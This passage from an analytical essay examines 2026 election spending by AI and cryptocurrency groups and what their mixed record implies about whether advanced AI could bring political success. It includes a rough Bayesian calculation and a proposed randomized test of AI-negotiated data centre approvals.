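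The groups did better in the primaries. White, in *Election results*, reports that 72 percent of the AI and cryptocurrency money spent on earlier primaries went to the winning side. Such figures can mislead, because a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman advertised an overall success rate of about 92 percent.

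Election results can also understate what the money achieves. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the spending was partly meant to punish legislators who push for state AI rules. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might quietly drop a similar bill, and election results would not show it. The network also benefits from inaction, as groups that oppose new laws usually do. It has not secured a single national rulebook, but every month without a strict federal law gives it part of what it wants.

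Brockman is a leading donor to the network that favours light regulation, and he also co-wrote OpenAI's call for shared limits. The two positions are compatible if he wants one national rule instead of fifty state ones. Still, a legislator could reasonably wonder which position OpenAI would fight for.

### How far the record counts against the optimists

This record is good evidence that owning the best AI doesn't yet bring political success. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The companies may have made little political use of their models, and their opponents can use many of the same ones. The companies also worked against one another, and some of their aims were already unpopular. Voters in Harwood got leaflets, while the chatbots that out-argued champion debaters did so in conversations that people had agreed to have.

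AI companies' poor political record is weaker evidence about superintelligence than about today's AI, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident that today's AI readily produces political success. The chance of a record this poor might be 20 percent if that claim is true and 80 percent if it is false, so the record should lower their confidence to 20 percent. Now suppose they are also 50 percent confident that a superintelligence could overcome most political obstacles. Today's companies would probably have done badly either way, so the chance of this record might be 70 percent if the claim is true and 80 percent if it is false. Their confidence should then fall only to about 47 percent.

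A fairer test would need companies to use AI openly and seriously. Suppose developers proposed data centres in 40 similar towns and, in 20 of them chosen at random, let an AI system interview every household, redesign the project and negotiate compensation. Residents would have equally good AI advice of their own. If ten of the towns with the AI system approved a data centre and only two of the other towns did, a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The result would support the optimists, especially if stronger models did better still and residents remained satisfied years later. An agreement between the United States and China to pace AI would also support them if it depended on a way of checking compliance that people had failed to find.

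The sceptics' case would be stronger if approval stayed equally rare in both groups of towns while the models kept improving. Their best evidence would be residents who understood the offer, believed the company would honour it, and still rejected it.
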